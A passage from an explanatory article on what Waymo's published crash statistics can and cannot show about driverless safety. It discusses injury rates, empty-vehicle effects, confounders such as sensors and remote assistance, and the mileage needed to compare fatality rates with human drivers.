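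IIHS criticizes the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not miles. Waymo is the only operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for the others. IIHS concludes that the system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a much larger fleet.

Jang compares the types of crashes rather than their number, so the analysis doesn't need mileage. The share of crashes that involve only one vehicle is 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles from all operators as for human drivers, depending on which crashes count as reportable. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the range is 0.23 to 0.46. These results are consistent with the large reductions in Waymo's figures, but the mix of crash types can't show whether the total is high or low.

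In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck the driverless vehicle about eight times as often as it struck them, so most of Waymo's 88 front-to-rear injury crashes were probably hits from behind. Jang considers whether abrupt braking might provoke these crashes, and notes that driverless vehicles were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. This is weak evidence against the possibility, because a car that brakes abruptly in moving traffic may still be moving when the vehicle behind hits it.

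The operators also write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the language model's classification of the descriptions matched this in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the contact points for the rear-end result.

### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, while a driverless taxi on its way to a passenger is empty. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. When the driverless vehicle had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap between the driverless and human injury rates.

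Adjusting Waymo's latest injury rate for the difference between 28% and 44% would raise it from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles. That is still 72% below the benchmark, or 59% below without the correction for unreported human crashes. The calculation is rough because Jang's figures come from only 167 driverless crashes, and trips with passengers may differ in route and speed from trips without them.

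Waymo responds that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also 82% below the benchmark. Empty cars may therefore make the reduction in injuries look larger than it is, but they can't account for most of it.

### Why the record doesn't isolate learning from logs

The benchmark describes ordinary drivers in the same cities, not the drivers a Waymo policy might have learned from. Lu and colleagues call their recorded drivers experts, and drivers in a company's test fleet are probably more careful than average. A policy could therefore be much safer than the average San Francisco motorist and still less safe than the drivers it learned from.

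It is also unclear how well the published research describes the cars on the road. Neither the ChauffeurNet paper nor the 2022 paper says that its policy drives the taxis. In the 2022 experiment, a separate internal planner supplied the difficulty ratings, and the new policy drove only in simulation. Waymo's safety page counts miles on the road and in simulation as its driver's experience, but doesn't explain which parts of the system learned from which.

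Even if the driving policy had learned entirely from logs, several other differences would affect its crash rate.

A computer doesn't drink or get tired, which may explain part of Waymo's lower crash rate. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that 11,904 of the 39,254 people killed on American roads in 2024 died in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and that 11,288 deaths were tied to speeding. If the same shares applied to the 58 serious crashes expected under Waymo's benchmark, and no crash fell into both groups, removing all the alcohol and speeding crashes would leave about 24. Waymo's three would still be 87% fewer, so drinking and speeding alone don't explain the result. Distraction and drowsiness could explain a good deal more, but the available mileage data don't separate attentive drivers from inattentive ones.

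The vehicle itself may explain part of Waymo's safety record. Its sensors cover all directions at once, which a driver's eyes can't do, and the cars are new. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, bodily injury claims were 92% below those for all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those for recent models, so vehicle age explains little of the difference. Better sensing could explain much more, especially at intersections, but nobody has published a comparison of the same policy with and without better sensing.

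Waymo chooses where its cars operate and can withdraw them from conditions they handle poorly. In May 2026 it paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how the cars deal with construction sites, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com. The benchmark accounts for where the cars drive, but it can't fully account for Waymo's freedom to stop driving in difficult conditions.

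Training in a simulator can include crashes that no log contains, as it did for DriveRL. A company can also impose limits that aren't learned from driving data. For example, Waymo designs its cars to follow the speed limit, and Lu and colleagues mention a rule-based fallback as a possible addition to BC-SAC. Such rules can lower the crash rate even if the learned policy has not improved.

In unusual situations, the car can ask a remote human assistant for information about its surroundings. Waymo says this has helped it expand safely. The crash record therefore reflects the whole service, including its staff.

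To isolate the effect of the training method, a trial would run two differently trained policies in the same cars, with the same sensors, rules and routes. Waymo's fleet is large enough for such a trial to detect a difference in minor crashes, but deliberately deploying the less safe policy would be hard to justify.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are so rare that the comparison becomes much weaker. The calculation is the one that gave 3,000 crash-free passes at the merge. For a human rate of $\mu$ deaths per mile and $n$ miles without a death, it becomes

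$$e^{-\mu n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\mu} \approx \frac{3.00}{\mu}.$$

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives the often-quoted figure of 275 million miles. The current rate is close to 1.09. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which requires 272 million miles. For the first half of 2026, Potter reports a federal estimate of 1.02, which would require 294 million. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimates 1.12 for the same half-year in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, which would require 267 million.

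Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance required with no deaths, but they include a fatal crash. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where an oncoming car hit and killed the rider, according to the tucson.com article's summary of the federal report. The test counts every death in a crash, whoever caused it. With one death, the required distance at the 2025 rate rises to 431 million miles.

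A good system could also easily fail the zero-death test. A system with one-fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over 272 million miles, so failing the test is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

At the 2025 national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. A driver no safer than average would have a 20% chance of at most one death over that distance. For this reason, Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes instead of reporting them separately. The combined figure is strong evidence of fewer severe crashes, but it can't show that deaths have fallen by the same proportion.

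The national rate is also an imperfect standard. It includes rural highways and freeways, where speeds are higher than on most of Waymo's routes, which probably makes it too lenient. But it also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while an automated fleet's record includes every fatal crash that any of its cars is in. That difference makes the national rate too strict. For example, if two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, killing one person, there is one death per 200 miles, yet each car has been in a fatal crash after 100 miles. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel.

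Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the system can avoid crashes like those that kill people now, but the simulations don't cover fatal crashes that only an automated car would cause.

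More miles will narrow the interval for the whole fleet, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software and hardware. At four million miles a week, a single version would need 68 weeks to cover 272 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.
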